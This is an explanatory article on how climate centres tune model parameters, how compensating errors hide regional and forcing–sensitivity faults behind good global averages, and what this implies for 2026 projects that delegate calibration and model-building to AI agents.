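# Lessons from climate model tuning for delegating model calibration to AI agents

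## What is climate model tuning, and what is being handed to AI agents?

Climate model tuning means adjusting uncertain numbers in a climate model, called parameters, until the simulated climate matches chosen observations, such as the average temperature of the Earth's surface. Climate centres have done this for decades, mostly by hand. In 2026, several research groups gave similar work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by running tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. Agents have adjusted the parameters of a cancer model and a cosmological simulation, and have written most of the code for a new Earth system model (a climate model that also includes things like the carbon in soils and plants).

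### From equations to parameters

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a three-dimensional grid and calculates, one short time step after another, how air, water and heat move between the cells. Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues (2022), in *Are general circulation models obsolete?*, write the whole calculation as one equation:

∂x/∂t = R(x) + U(x) + P(x) + F

Here x is the state of the system (winds, temperatures, humidity, salinity and so on), and the left side is its rate of change. R represents fluid motions large enough for the grid to resolve, U represents motions too small for it to resolve, and P represents other processes, such as cloud and rain formation. F represents influences from outside the model, such as volcanic eruptions and human carbon dioxide emissions.

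Climate models today typically use a grid spacing of about 50 kilometres. Even at that resolution, simulating a century takes about three million time steps over twenty million grid points. A thunderstorm about ten kilometres across is much smaller than a grid cell, so the equations solved on the grid cannot represent it. Modellers instead use a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of a small process from the large-scale conditions in the cell. A finer grid would capture smaller processes, but some would still be too small to resolve, because turbulent motion continues down to the scale of molecules.

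Every parameterization contains parameters, which are numbers that somebody has to choose. Some have a physical meaning, such as the fall speed of ice crystals. Others exist only because of the simplification. For example, a formula that represents many rising air plumes as one average plume needs a rate at which that plume mixes with the surrounding air. Nobody can measure this rate, because the average plume does not exist in the real atmosphere. Theory and observation usually narrow such a number only to a range.

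Balaji and colleagues call this parametric uncertainty. They distinguish it from structural error, where no choice of parameters fits what scientists know, so the fault must lie in the equations. Tuning can hide a structural error but cannot remove it.

### What tuning is for

The most important quantity in tuning is the top-of-atmosphere energy balance, which is the sunlight the Earth absorbs minus the heat it radiates to space, in watts per square metre. About 340 watts per square metre of sunlight arrive, and in today's warming climate the oceans take up a surplus of roughly 0.5. According to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017), a change of 1 watt per square metre typically moves a coupled model's surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 kelvin (one kelvin is the same step as one degree Celsius). Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per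 square metre, so a 5 per cent error in that effect is enough to cause such a change. Neither models nor observations determine this effect that accurately, and without tuning a model drifts away from today's climate.

Two further quantities describe how a model responds when something disturbs the balance. Radiative forcing is the change in the balance that an outside influence causes. Added carbon dioxide pushes towards warming, while particles from air pollution push, on the whole, towards cooling. Climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming after carbon dioxide doubles. It is a result of running the model, not an input. As Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) explain in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, modellers usually measure it by abruptly quadrupling the carbon dioxide, running the model for 150 years, extrapolating to the warming at which the energy balance would close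 again, and halving the answer. The result depends heavily on the parameterizations of clouds and convection, and therefore on the kind of numbers that tuners adjust. Climate centres run the same experiments and publish the results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), a main source for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so a model's sensitivity matters well beyond the centre that built it.

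Hourdin and colleagues define tuning using the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1922 division of modelling into three steps: formulating the model, estimating its parameters, and estimating the uncertainty. Tuning is the second step. Once the grid and equations are settled, the tuner picks parameter values that make some measure of the distance between output and observations small, or at least acceptable. Most fields would call this calibration, and Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers*, use the two words interchangeably. Some climate modellers avoid "calibration" because they know that adjusting parameters also compensates, deliberately or not, for defects in the formulation, often without their knowing which ones.

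Fisher's first two steps overlap in practice. Mauritsen and Roeckner are willing to use "tuning" for any change guided by the model's results. In this wide sense, a team tunes its model when it picks a finer grid because the rainfall looks better, or rewrites a formula after a bad simulation.

The observations also don't single out one best setting. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012) presents three plausible versions of the Max Planck Institute's Earth system model, each tuned differently, so somebody has to choose among them.

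### One cloud parameter at three levels

Modelers tune a climate model at three levels, starting with a single parameterization, then a component such as the whole atmosphere or ocean, and finally the coupled system in which the components interact. An example of how the work changes between levels is the tuning of the critical in-cloud liquid water content in the model of the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in Paris. This parameter governs how much liquid water a cloud holds before the model turns it into rain.

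When tuning a single parameterization, the modeller wants the threshold to produce believable clouds. In *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning*, Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues (2020) include the threshold among the parameters of a scheme for low clouds and convection. They run one vertical column of the model on well-documented cloud scenes and compare it with large-eddy simulations, which cover a small area on a grid fine enough to resolve convective motions. They keep the parameter values for which the column matches the fine simulation within a stated tolerance. This test takes little enough computing power that it doesn't need a supercomputer.

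At the component level, modellers run the whole atmosphere model over prescribed sea surface temperatures. A higher threshold leaves more water in the clouds, which then reflect more sunlight. When the IPSL modellers varied the threshold by 50 per cent in either direction, the top-of-atmosphere balance changed by 2 or 3 watts per square metre, several times the surplus that the real oceans take up.

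In the coupled model, the sea surface temperature is free to drift, and the IPSL team used the same threshold as the last fine control. After each new version of the model, they adjusted the threshold to bring the average sea surface temperature back to within about 0.1 kelvin of the previous version's. The final threshold was 0.65 grams of water per kilogram of air.

Modellers judge a threshold in the single-column model by how realistically the clouds behave, but in the coupled model by whether the planet has the right temperature. A wrong value can pass the second test as easily as a correct one if it makes up for a fault elsewhere, such as sea ice that reflects too little sunlight. Modellers call mistakes that cancel in this way compensating errors. The IPSL team knew of this danger, so through more than two years and fifteen versions of hand-tuning, they also kept running single-column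 cases to check that they had not pushed the clouds too far.

### Three degrees of delegation

How much of the tuning a modeller can delegate depends on who picks the parameter values, who writes the equations and who decides what counts as a good result.

| Degree of delegation | Who picks the next parameter values | Who writes the equations | Who decides what a good result is |
|---|---|---|---|
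| Search by algorithm | A numerical method | People | People |
| Proposal by an agent | A language model, which also gives reasons | People | People |
| Model-building by an agent | An agent, or a numerical method that it uses | An agent, under human instructions | People, with the agent taking a share |

Algorithmic search is the established alternative to tuning by hand. *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization* quotes the Max Planck modellers describing their own hand-tuning as "artisanal in character". The work is laborious. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* reports varying 13 parameters and drawing on about 300 simulations to prepare a hand-tuned baseline of the German ICON atmosphere model. Hand-tuning is also hard for outsiders to repeat, which is one reason for the approach in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*.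 The modellers run a limited set of simulations with random parameter values and use them to train an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts what the slow climate model would produce at other values.

The algorithm only searches for parameter values, and people still choose the targets, weights and tolerances. Hourdin and colleagues argue in their 2017 survey of the field that an objective method merely shows where expert judgement is needed and requires the modeller to express that judgement in numbers.

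With proposal by an agent, a language model takes the place of the search rule. The task itself stays the same. Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, write it as

θ̂ = argmin d(M(θ), x_target), subject to Σ c(θ_t) ≤ B

where M(θ) is the simulator's output at parameter values θ, x_target is the target, d measures the mismatch, and the summed cost c of all the trial runs must stay within a budget B. A conventional optimiser works on this from the numbers alone. An agent can also use a description of what each parameter does, along with whatever its training data contained about the subject.

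The clearest account of the loop comes from medicine. Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, use an agent to tune a model of how anal cancer develops, and the steps would look much the same for a cloud scheme:

1. The agent reads a description of the model, the parameters with their meanings and permitted ranges, the targets, and the history of every earlier attempt with its errors.
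2. It proposes a new set of parameter values and writes a short rationale, saying what the last errors indicate and why the new values should do better.
3. The harness, the software around the agent, checks the proposal against the permitted ranges and runs the simulation.
4. The harness records the outputs and returns the errors, as an overall score and also broken down by group (here, by age), with the sign of each miss.
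5. The agent reads these and proposes again, until the budget runs out. The best permitted attempt becomes the result.

This agent cannot start a simulation itself, edit the calibration code or alter the constraints, so a bad proposal can only waste one run. Tirapongprasert and Ho's agent has more freedom. It can read the simulator's source code, test ideas on a quick approximate calculation first, and keep notes to use after the harness wipes its memory, which happens after each computationally intensive run. Both designs produce a single best set of values and omit Fisher's third step, estimating uncertainty, unless people add it.

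An agent that builds models takes on Fisher's first step as well. Lamb (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, works on the growth of cloud droplets into rain, the process that the IPSL rain threshold helps to represent. A tuner would choose a value for the threshold, whereas Lamb's agents can replace the formula that contains it, then revise the new formula using its errors against detailed droplet simulations. This work is done on a single parameterization, and Lamb warns that good performance there does not guarantee good performance after coupling, when other processes can amplify small errors or change which scheme performs best.

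The largest project of this kind so far is legoESM, an Earth system model of about 620,000 lines that coding agents mostly wrote in nine months. In *legoESM*, Gentine, Balwada and colleagues (2026) describe how scientists and agents divided the work. The scientists wrote a contract specifying which quantities the code must conserve, which units it must use and how each part should behave. They also decided which reference model each component should reproduce. The agents wrote and tested the code, helped to judge whether the simulations looked physically realistic, and traced errors to particular processes. When the land model started with too little carbon in the soils of the far north, the agents kept changing both the parameters and the structure of its carbon scheme until the starting values were realistic. Agents were therefore reformulating the model and estimating its parameters together,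 in a workflow where agents also helped to assess the results. Gentine and colleagues report that the agents needed supervision because they tended to lose track of the objective without it.

An agent can try far more combinations of parameter values than a human modeller, so it has more chances to find one in which errors cancel out. It can also record its reasons at every step, which human tuners have seldom done. Delegation could therefore make tuning worse or better, and the effect may differ from one failure to the next. Which known failures of tuning worsen as more of the work is delegated, and which of climate modellers' safeguards still hold when an agent does the tuning?

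## What do climate centres tune to, and what can a good global average hide?

Nearly all climate centres tune their models, and most give top priority to the net flow of energy at the top of the atmosphere. Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 centres in August and September 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters to obtain properties such as a balanced energy budget. From a list of 26 possible targets, 70 per cent of the centres called the net top-of-atmosphere flux decisive, and 26 per cent called the global mean surface temperature decisive. The centres agreed much less about the rest, and only 8 of the 26 targets were decisive or very important to at least 35 per cent of them. Priorities differ because the centres have different interests. A group that works mainly on European climate may care most about the heat that the North Atlantic carries northwards, while another may care most about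 tropical convection.

The parameters that centres adjust mostly control how much sunlight the planet reflects and how much heat escapes from it.

| Part of the model | How often centres adjust it | Share of centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud microphysics (how droplets and ice crystals grow and fall) | Frequently | 65% |
| Convection | Frequently | 52% |
| Cloud fraction (how much of a grid cell is cloudy) | Frequently | 52% |
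| Albedo (reflectivity) of snow | Occasionally | 79% |
| Albedo of sea ice | Occasionally | 57% |
| Mixing in the ocean | Occasionally | 57% |
| Drag of mountains on the wind | Occasionally | 57% |
| Optical properties of clouds | Occasionally | 48% |

The centres also thought that cloud physics and convection were the most likely sources of error in their models. Tuners therefore mostly adjust parameters in the equations they trust least. That is reasonable, because those parameters have wide plausible ranges, but it makes a well-tuned energy budget weak evidence that the model simulates clouds correctly. Most tuning is also done at scales much larger than an individual cloud. Only 44 per cent of centres use single-column models, while 83 per cent adjust parameters in an atmosphere model over fixed sea surface temperatures and 74 per cent do so in a coupled model of the preindustrial climate.

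All the centres thought tuning was justified. 91 per cent accepted tuning to the global temperature or the radiation balance, but only 52 per cent accepted tuning the radiative effect of clouds in separate weather regimes. The groups were attending a meeting about tuning, so the field as a whole may approve of it less.

### Why the energy balance comes first

A coupled model that absorbs more energy than it loses will warm until the extra heat it radiates closes the gap. In the models that Hourdin and colleagues reviewed, each kelvin of warming increases the loss to space by 0.6 to 1.8 watts per square metre. At those rates, an imbalance of 1 watt per square metre causes a drift of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 kelvin, close to the 0.5 to 1.5 kelvin they quote for coupled simulations. This drift can be as large as the Earth's warming between the start of the industrial era and the time of their survey,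 which was about 1 kelvin.

*LMDZ6A* (Hourdin, Rio and colleagues, 2020) describes the atmosphere component of the IPSL model. It estimates that modellers who rely only on first principles and well-constrained parameters can calculate the radiative effect of clouds to within about 10 watts per square metre at best. Yet CMIP models typically come within about 1 kelvin of today's global temperature, so the paper concludes that every centre in CMIP must tune its model in one way or another.

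Tuning the clouds replaced a worse method, called flux correction. Early coupled models drifted so fast that modellers artificially added or removed heat and fresh water to keep them stable. In their 2012 paper, excerpted on the blog Science of Doom, the Max Planck modellers point out that tuning also compensates for errors without necessarily removing them.

A balanced energy budget doesn't guarantee the right temperature either. Across two CMIP generations, the coldest and warmest models differed by almost 3 kelvin, about four times the observed twentieth-century warming, and most models were too cold. Energy leaks are a suspected cause of the cold bias. Some models lose energy through numerical errors, so they stabilise with more energy entering at the top of the atmosphere than leaving it. If the tuner sets the balance as though such a model conserved energy, the simulated planet ends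 up too cold.

The uncertainty of the satellite measurements is much larger than the half-watt surplus that the oceans take up, so the producers of the standard satellite data set adjust its fluxes to agree with that surplus. A model that matches the data set's net flux therefore matches an estimate of ocean warming more than an independent measurement from space.

### One parameter, two flows of energy

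For example, a tuner can shift the model's energy balance by changing how fast ice crystals fall. Ice clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping outgoing heat. If the crystals fall faster, the clouds lose ice, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and radiates more heat to space.

Four model versions from three centres (the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States, the Max Planck Institute and IPSL) use the same formula for the fall speed, multiplied by a scaling factor. Hourdin and colleagues compared multi-year simulations in which the modellers changed only that factor. A larger factor raised both the absorbed sunlight and the outgoing heat. Tuners want each to be near the observed 240 watts per square metre, give or take 4. The net balance is the difference between the two, so it can be right when both are wrong. A simulated planet that absorbs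 and radiates 246 watts per square metre has the same net balance as one that absorbs and radiates 240, even though its clouds are wrong.

Something similar happened with the IPSL model for CMIP6, the sixth phase of the intercomparison project. The team let the scaling factor vary from 0.3 to 2 and chose 0.8. Hourdin, Rio and colleagues call this value relatively high, a compromise to restore the radiative balance that left the model with too few high clouds. According to a companion paper, *Improved representation of clouds in the atmospheric component*, the radiative balance agrees closely with satellite data, but high clouds are too scarce globally and low clouds too extensive in the middle and high latitudes.

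### Three plausible versions of one model

Because many parameters affect the same balance, a tuner can reach it by more than one route. The Max Planck modellers' account of their final adjustments, as Science of Doom quotes it, shows how many choices one tuning involves:

1. They reduced two parameters for the drag of mountains on the wind from 0.7 to 0.5. This improved winds and air pressure in the Northern Hemisphere and made the distribution of Arctic sea ice far more realistic.
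2. They doubled the rate at which convective clouds turn water into rain, to bring the outgoing heat closer to satellite estimates.
3. The coupled model was now clearly too warm. After trying several cloud parameters, they mainly raised a factor for the evenness of liquid clouds, from 0.70 to 0.77. This made low clouds more reflective and cooled the planet.
4. They raised a sea-ice parameter from 1/2 to 2/3 in order to increase the volume of Arctic ice from 18,000 to 22,000 cubic kilometres.

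At the third step, the modellers could have used another parameter for the cooling. They had kept notes, so they could revisit such decisions and build alternative versions. *Tuning the climate of a global model* presents these three versions. The choice among them affected climate sensitivity less than the team had expected, which they called reassuring in many ways.

This is reassuring about that model. But the three versions came from one team, shared the same equations and lay close to choices the team had already considered, so they don't show what a wider search would find. A good energy balance also doesn't determine the sensitivity once the equations change as well. Hourdin, Rio and colleagues carefully tuned the energy balance in the IPSL model's versions for both the fifth and sixth phases of CMIP, and did not tune sensitivity in either. Sensitivity still rose from 4.1 to 4.8 kelvin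 between the two versions.

### How opposite errors add up to zero

A global mean can also be right when the map behind it is wrong. Let e be the error in the energy balance of a region and a the region's share of the Earth's surface. Then

global mean error = Σ a·e

root-mean-square error = √(Σ a·e²)

In the first formula, positive and negative errors cancel. In the second they cannot, because squaring makes every term positive.

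Suppose that a model has too little cloud over one quarter of the globe, which therefore absorbs 8 watts per square metre too much, and that the other three quarters are perfect. The global mean error is +2, enough to make the coupled model 1 to 3 kelvin too warm. The tuner cannot find the missing clouds, but has a parameter that brightens clouds over the other three quarters. Brightening them until they reflect an extra 2.67 watts solves the problem, as far as the global mean goes:

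0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2.67 = 0

√(0.25 × 8² + 0.75 × 2.67²) ≈ 4.6

| State of the model | Error over one quarter | Error over three quarters | Global mean error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | +8 | 0 | +2 | 4.0 |
| After brightening clouds elsewhere | +8 | −2.67 | 0 | 4.6 |
| After brightening clouds everywhere by 2 | +6 | −2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| After repairing the missing clouds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

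(All values are in watts per square metre.)

The tuner has met the target but made the regional energy balance less accurate. Three quarters of the planet had the right balance before tuning, and no part of it does now. A uniform adjustment would have done less harm but would still have left most of the original error. A person, an algorithm or an agent that receives only the global mean as its score cannot distinguish between the last three rows.

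Regional errors of any size can cancel in the global mean. Doubling both regional errors, to +16 and −5.33, still gives a mean of zero. These errors matter because differences in heating between latitudes drive the large-scale winds, and differences between land and sea drive the monsoons.

### Clouds that are too few and too bright

The best-documented real case of such cancelling concerns low clouds over tropical oceans. Nam, Bony and colleagues (2012), in *The 'too few, too bright' tropical low-cloud problem in CMIP5 models*, compared models with satellite observations from June 2006 to December 2008. For eight of the models, they could use satellite simulators, which calculate what a satellite would detect if it flew over the model's atmosphere. Without this software, models and instruments define a cloud differently.

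Low clouds cover about 30 per cent of the tropics, and all but one of the models had less. The models' low clouds were also too reflective. To separate brightness from amount, Nam and colleagues looked only at places with almost no cloud above the low cloud. For the same low-cloud cover, every model's clouds had a stronger cooling effect than the real ones. In some models, reflected sunlight increased with cloud cover at up to twice the observed rate.

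These errors did not upset the energy budget because the models had too few clouds, which partly made up for the clouds being too bright. The models also placed high clouds above low ones too often, and since high clouds trap more heat, this offset some of the excess cooling.

The problem persisted in the next generation of models. Konsta, Dufresne and colleagues (2022), in *Low-level marine tropical clouds in six CMIP6 models are too few*, found a median cloud reflectance of about 0.15 in the observations and 0.25 to 0.40 in the models, which averaged about 0.35. Along the eastern edges of the tropical oceans, where real low cloud is almost unbroken, the models' average cover was only about 0.7. They attribute the combination of too few clouds and too much brightness mainly to the tuning of the radiation budget. If a model's clouds are too bright, tuning it to reflect the right amount of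 sunlight leaves it with too few clouds.

A rough calculation shows why the pairing matters for a changing climate. If reflected sunlight is proportional to cloud cover times reflectance, a cover of 30 per cent at a reflectance of 0.2 gives the same result, 0.06, as a cover of 20 per cent at 0.3. If cover then shrinks by 5 percentage points in both cases, the result falls by 0.010 in the first case and by 0.015 in the second, which is 50 per cent more. Errors that cancelled in the climate the modeller tuned to therefore no longer cancel when the clouds change. Nam and colleagues expect overly bright clouds to strengthen the feedback from low clouds, whether it increases or reduces warming, and so to widen the disagreement between models about future warming.

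In the observations, clouds become more reflective as the lower atmosphere becomes more stable, but in all six models that Konsta and colleagues examined, they become less reflective. Tuning is unlikely to fix this, because the cause is probably in the equations, which don't allow enough for the patchiness of real clouds within a grid cell. A parameter that dims all the clouds would improve the median reflectance but leave the relationship with stability reversed.

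### Warm oceans and a doubled rain belt

Other regional errors appear in model after model, regardless of which centre built the model or how it was tuned. The main tropical rain belt in the Pacific lies mostly north of the equator, but many models produce a second one to the south. Models also make the eastern tropical oceans too warm. Hourdin and colleagues list both among the errors that tuning often fails to remove, and they attribute many such errors to approximations in the key parameterizations and to how those parameterizations interact.

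The ocean errors can be very large. *Spatial variation of future trends in Atlantic upwelling cells from two CMIP6 models* (2025) compares five CMIP6 models with satellite measurements along the Atlantic coasts of Africa. Off south-western Africa, the models are more than 3 degrees Celsius too warm in the subtropics, and the error grows to 9 degrees towards the equator. The maximum error in one of the five models was only 3 degrees. A model can be this wrong off Namibia and Angola and still have a very accurate global mean temperature, because the area is small and many other regions are too cold.

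In *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a literature review, Brown, Bischof and colleagues (2026) report that weak winds, too little vertical mixing in the ocean and inaccurate cloud cover all contribute to the warmth. Parts of the Southern Ocean's surface have also been too warm through several generations of models. The review links this to clouds and to the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current system that carries warm water north and returns cold water at depth. In both regions, a tuner could cool the surface by brightening the clouds even where the fault is in the ocean.

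How much these errors matter is debatable. According to earlier work cited in *Spatial variation of future trends in Atlantic upwelling cells*, a model can have large temperature errors without losing much predictive skill, as long as it captures the variations around its average. This argument is stronger for seasonal swings than for long-term warming. Brown and colleagues warn that errors in the pattern of sea surface temperature could limit a model's ability to reproduce the relation between global warming and climate sensitivity.

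Tuners often leave such errors alone because they don't know which parameter to change. The Max Planck modellers wrote that they could trace how a cloud parameter affects the global temperature, but knew of no similar chain of cause and effect for tropical variability, the strength of the Atlantic overturning or regional ocean temperatures. They monitored these and made decisions based on what they called a weak understanding. Tuning harder for one target can also make another worse. For example, tuning a model to improve week-to-week variations in tropical rainfall often makes its average climate less accurate.

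### What IPSL gained by tuning to regions

The IPSL team tried to deal with some regional errors directly by setting targets at several scales for its CMIP6 model. Hourdin, Rio and colleagues published the largest error the team would accept for many of these targets, along with a list of what it had not tuned.

| Target | Largest acceptable error |
|---|---|
| Net top-of-atmosphere flux, global mean | 0.2 W/m² |
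| Reflected sunlight, outgoing heat and the effect of clouds on each, global means | 5 W/m² |
| The same fluxes at each latitude | 10 W/m² |
| The same fluxes in separate tropical weather regimes | 20 W/m² |
| Excess warmth of the eastern tropical oceans and the ocean around Antarctica | 1 K |
| Global rainfall, observed climate trends, climate sensitivity | Not a target |

The tolerance for a tropical weather regime is a hundred times the tolerance for the global mean. Even though the project set regional targets, they were loose enough for sizeable regional errors to remain and cancel out in the global mean.

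To correct the warm eastern oceans, the team looked for an early sign of the error in the atmosphere model alone, because testing each new setting in the coupled model would have been slow. The CMIP5 models whose atmosphere put too much heat into the eastern tropical oceans, compared with the rest of the tropics, also had oceans that became too warm there after coupling. With the CMIP6 models included, the correlation is 0.85. The team therefore tuned its low clouds and convection to reduce this regional excess rather than the total error in the flux. This target avoids the kind of cancellation in the worked example, because an error elsewhere in the tropics shows up in the comparison instead of hiding the fault. The method had a weaker basis for the ocean around Antarctica, where the correlation was 0.60.

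Both warm errors became smaller, partly because of tuning and partly because the team had repaired the equations. An earlier version had switched off the scheme for rising air plumes in regions of persistent low cloud, because the plumes were drying the clouds out. This workaround gave those regions more cloud but made their warm error worse. The clouds sat too close to the sea and sent too much heat down to it, while moist air collected near the surface and reduced the cooling from evaporation. For CMIP6, the team changed the rule for how plumes shed air near the cloud top, and could then leave the scheme on everywhere. Hourdin, Rio and colleagues say they cannot separate the influence of better physics on the clouds' radiative effect from that of better tuning.

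Working at the regional scale also exposed old compensating errors. In an early version, the model sent too little heat from the atmosphere down to the ice sheets. That version compensated with an unrealistically low ice reflectivity, which made the ice absorb extra sunlight. A new radiation code improved the heat flux by as much as 10 watts per square metre over the Antarctic plateau, and the team gave the ice a realistic reflectivity.

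In another case, tuning exposed a fault in the model's equations. The model produced a little rain almost every day over the tropical oceans. The team could get more dry days by increasing the number of cold pools, the patches of chilled air that form under thunderstorms, but this made rainfall over the continents worse. The team therefore used two values, one cold pool per 32 km by 32 km square over the oceans and one per 350 km by 350 km square over land. These values fit observations that cold pools tend to be smaller and closer together at sea. Still, Hourdin and colleagues had advised in their survey paper that a parameter that needs different values in different regions is a reason to revisit the formula. The team was already testing a scheme that would calculate the number of cold pools.

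Many errors remained. Rainfall improved over the Sahel and the Amazon but became much too heavy in the rain belts over the Atlantic and Pacific. Global rainfall was 15 per cent above the satellite-based estimate, and the team had stopped tuning it, partly because nearly all models produce too much rain and partly because the observations may miss light rain. The Sahara stayed too cold, and mountain regions became colder than before, for reasons nobody could explain.

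Even a regional average can hide errors. In the western Pacific, the earlier version matched mean rainfall much better than the new one, probably because it produced unrealistic storms the size of a single grid cell. On a 50-kilometre grid, these storms often dropped more than a metre of rain in a day, while the observed maximum is about 200 to 300 millimetres. When the team removed the storms, the average became less accurate.

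Slides on the project by Hourdin, Rio and colleagues, titled *Reduction of systematic errors in climate models*, list 2,400 simulations, each covering 2 to 30 years for the atmosphere alone or 50 to 300 years for the coupled model. Even so, the team ran out of time to tune rainfall as far as it had intended. Changing the convection scheme altered the radiation, which then altered the convection. The team doubted that anyone could tune the two together by hand and expected to need machine learning. The case for handing over the search therefore comes partly from the people who did it manually, and it is strongest for the regional targets that a global average hides.

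### How large the regional errors are in 2026

The review by Brown and colleagues, released as a preprint in July 2026, covers CMIP6 and earlier generations of models in preparation for CMIP7. They find that newer models have reduced many errors, but long-standing ones remain in the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Some have grown, such as the error in the surface of the Atlantic, which is too fresh in CMIP5 and even more so in CMIP6.

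Averaging across models can be as misleading as averaging across the globe. The mean strength of the Atlantic overturning in CMIP6 is 16 to 18 million cubic metres per second, close to the observed 17, but individual models range from about 10 to 23. The average Arctic sea ice area is also close to observations, but individual models have up to 8 million square kilometres too much in winter. Around Antarctica, the most extreme models have 10 million square kilometres too much or too little ice, and some models have less at the height of winter than others have at the end of summer.

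Errors also cancel across depths. Between 1970 and 2020, the simulated oceans warmed too fast in the top 200 metres and too slowly between about 400 and 2,000 metres. These errors cancel in the average over the top 700 metres, so a tuner who targeted that average would see nothing to correct. Similarly, Brown and colleagues note that some models reach a sufficient average amount of sea ice because inaccurate processes offset one another.

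They suspect that uncertainty about the Atlantic overturning comes more from differences in model structure than from the choice of parameter values. They therefore propose improvements that tuning alone cannot supply: finer grids, better formulas for mixing and for the flow of dense water over undersea ridges, and ice sheets that interact with the ocean.

The models for CMIP7 may do better. A project report to DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, describes much smaller errors on 16 atmospheric measures in the new German model ICON-XPP than a year earlier. In October 2025 the model's tuning was still unfinished and was using most of the project's computing time.

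## How can a model match past warming for the wrong reasons?

Errors in different regions can cancel in a global average, and errors in a model's forcing can cancel errors in its climate sensitivity. How much a model warms between the nineteenth century and today depends mainly on these two properties, and scientists know neither precisely. A model that is too sensitive can still reproduce the observed warming if its forcing is too weak. The cloud parameters that tuners adjust for the energy balance can change both its sensitivity and its forcing.

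### Two models with the same past

The compensation follows from a short calculation. Let T be the warming since preindustrial times, F the forcing, and N the surplus of energy entering at the top of the atmosphere. A warmer planet loses more energy to space. The feedback parameter λ, a negative number, measures how much the balance changes per kelvin of warming:

N = F + λT

While the forcing keeps rising, most of the surplus goes into the deep ocean, roughly in proportion to the warming at the surface. Call the factor κ:

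N ≈ κT

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for T gives

T ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Hourdin and colleagues use this formula in their survey paper. In the climate models they consider, κ ranges from about 0.5 to 1.2 watts per square metre per kelvin, and κ − λ averages about 2. With the 2003 forcing of about 1.7 watts per square metre, the formula gives a warming of 0.85 kelvin.

The same equations give the climate sensitivity. Once the ocean has finished warming, N is zero, κ no longer matters, and T = −F/λ. Doubling carbon dioxide adds a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the sensitivity is −3.7/λ.

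Now take two invented models with the same ocean, κ = 0.7.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback parameter λ (W/m² per K) | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| κ − λ (W/m² per K) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Forcing so far (W/m²) | 1.7 | 1.275 |
| Warming so far (K) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Climate sensitivity (K) | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Model B has a quarter less forcing than model A, and its κ − λ is also a quarter smaller, so both models produce the same past warming. Nobody could choose between them from that warming alone, yet B will eventually warm by almost 1.8 kelvin more than A for every doubling of carbon dioxide.

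### Why the disagreement appears only in the future

Scientists know the forcing from greenhouse gases fairly well but know much less about aerosols, the small particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, calculated the forcing in CMIP5 models and found an average of 2.4 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases in 2003. If A and B both have that value, aerosols must offset 0.7 watts per square metre of it in A and 1.125 in B to match past warming. Their results then diverge when the mixture of greenhouse gases and aerosols changes.

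| Scenario | Warming in A (K) | Warming in B (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Greenhouse and aerosol forcing both double | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Greenhouse forcing doubles, aerosols stay the same | 2.05 | 2.45 |
| Greenhouse forcing doubles, aerosols disappear | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| The same, after the ocean has finished warming | 3.7 | 6.0 |

The two errors cancel only while aerosols keep pace with greenhouse gases. If greenhouse gases outgrow aerosols, A and B will diverge, because each additional watt per square metre warms A by 0.5 kelvin and B by 0.67. This will probably happen, since aerosols stay in the air for a much shorter time than carbon dioxide and governments are cutting them to protect people's health. *Strong present-day aerosol cooling implies a hot future* argues that if aerosols are hiding a lot of warming now, the planet must be sensitive, and future warming could reach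 or pass the top of the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected at the time.

Two real models show a similar pattern. In data from Forster and colleagues, the Australian model CSIRO-Mk3-6-0 and the Norwegian model NorESM1-M had both warmed by 0.7 kelvin by 2003. The Australian model had a forcing of 0.9 watts per square metre and a sensitivity of 4.1 kelvin, while the Norwegian model had a forcing of 1.4 and a sensitivity of 2.8. By the 2090s, in the highest-emissions scenario, the Australian model had warmed by 4.8 kelvin and the Norwegian model by 4.0. Across the CMIP5 models, differences in forcing explained the largest share (49 per cent) of the differences in warming in 2010. By 2095, in a moderate-emissions scenario, differences in feedback explained the largest share (42 per cent).

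### A correlation that weakened

If models match past warming through this kind of compensation, more sensitive models should have smaller forcings. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found this relation across a wide range of models. The models' total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two, largely because their aerosol forcing differed by a factor of three. *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (Knutti, 2008) found a correlation of about −0.5 between forcing and sensitivity in the next set of models, CMIP3, which Knutti thought was unlikely to be a coincidence.

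Forster and colleagues repeated the comparison for CMIP5, using the inverse relation that Kiehl had proposed.

| Set of models | Variation in forcing that the relation explains |
|---|---|
| Kiehl's older models | 50% |
| CMIP3 | 24% |
| CMIP5, all models | 19% (not statistically significant) |
| CMIP5, only models that match the observed century-long trend | 74% |

The relation is weaker in CMIP5 because many of its models don't match the observed warming. Their warming by 2003 ranged from 0.3 to 1.8 kelvin, and models with a forcing above about 2 watts per square metre had typically warmed too much. Forster and colleagues therefore saw no sign that modelling groups in general were adjusting aerosols to reproduce the trend.

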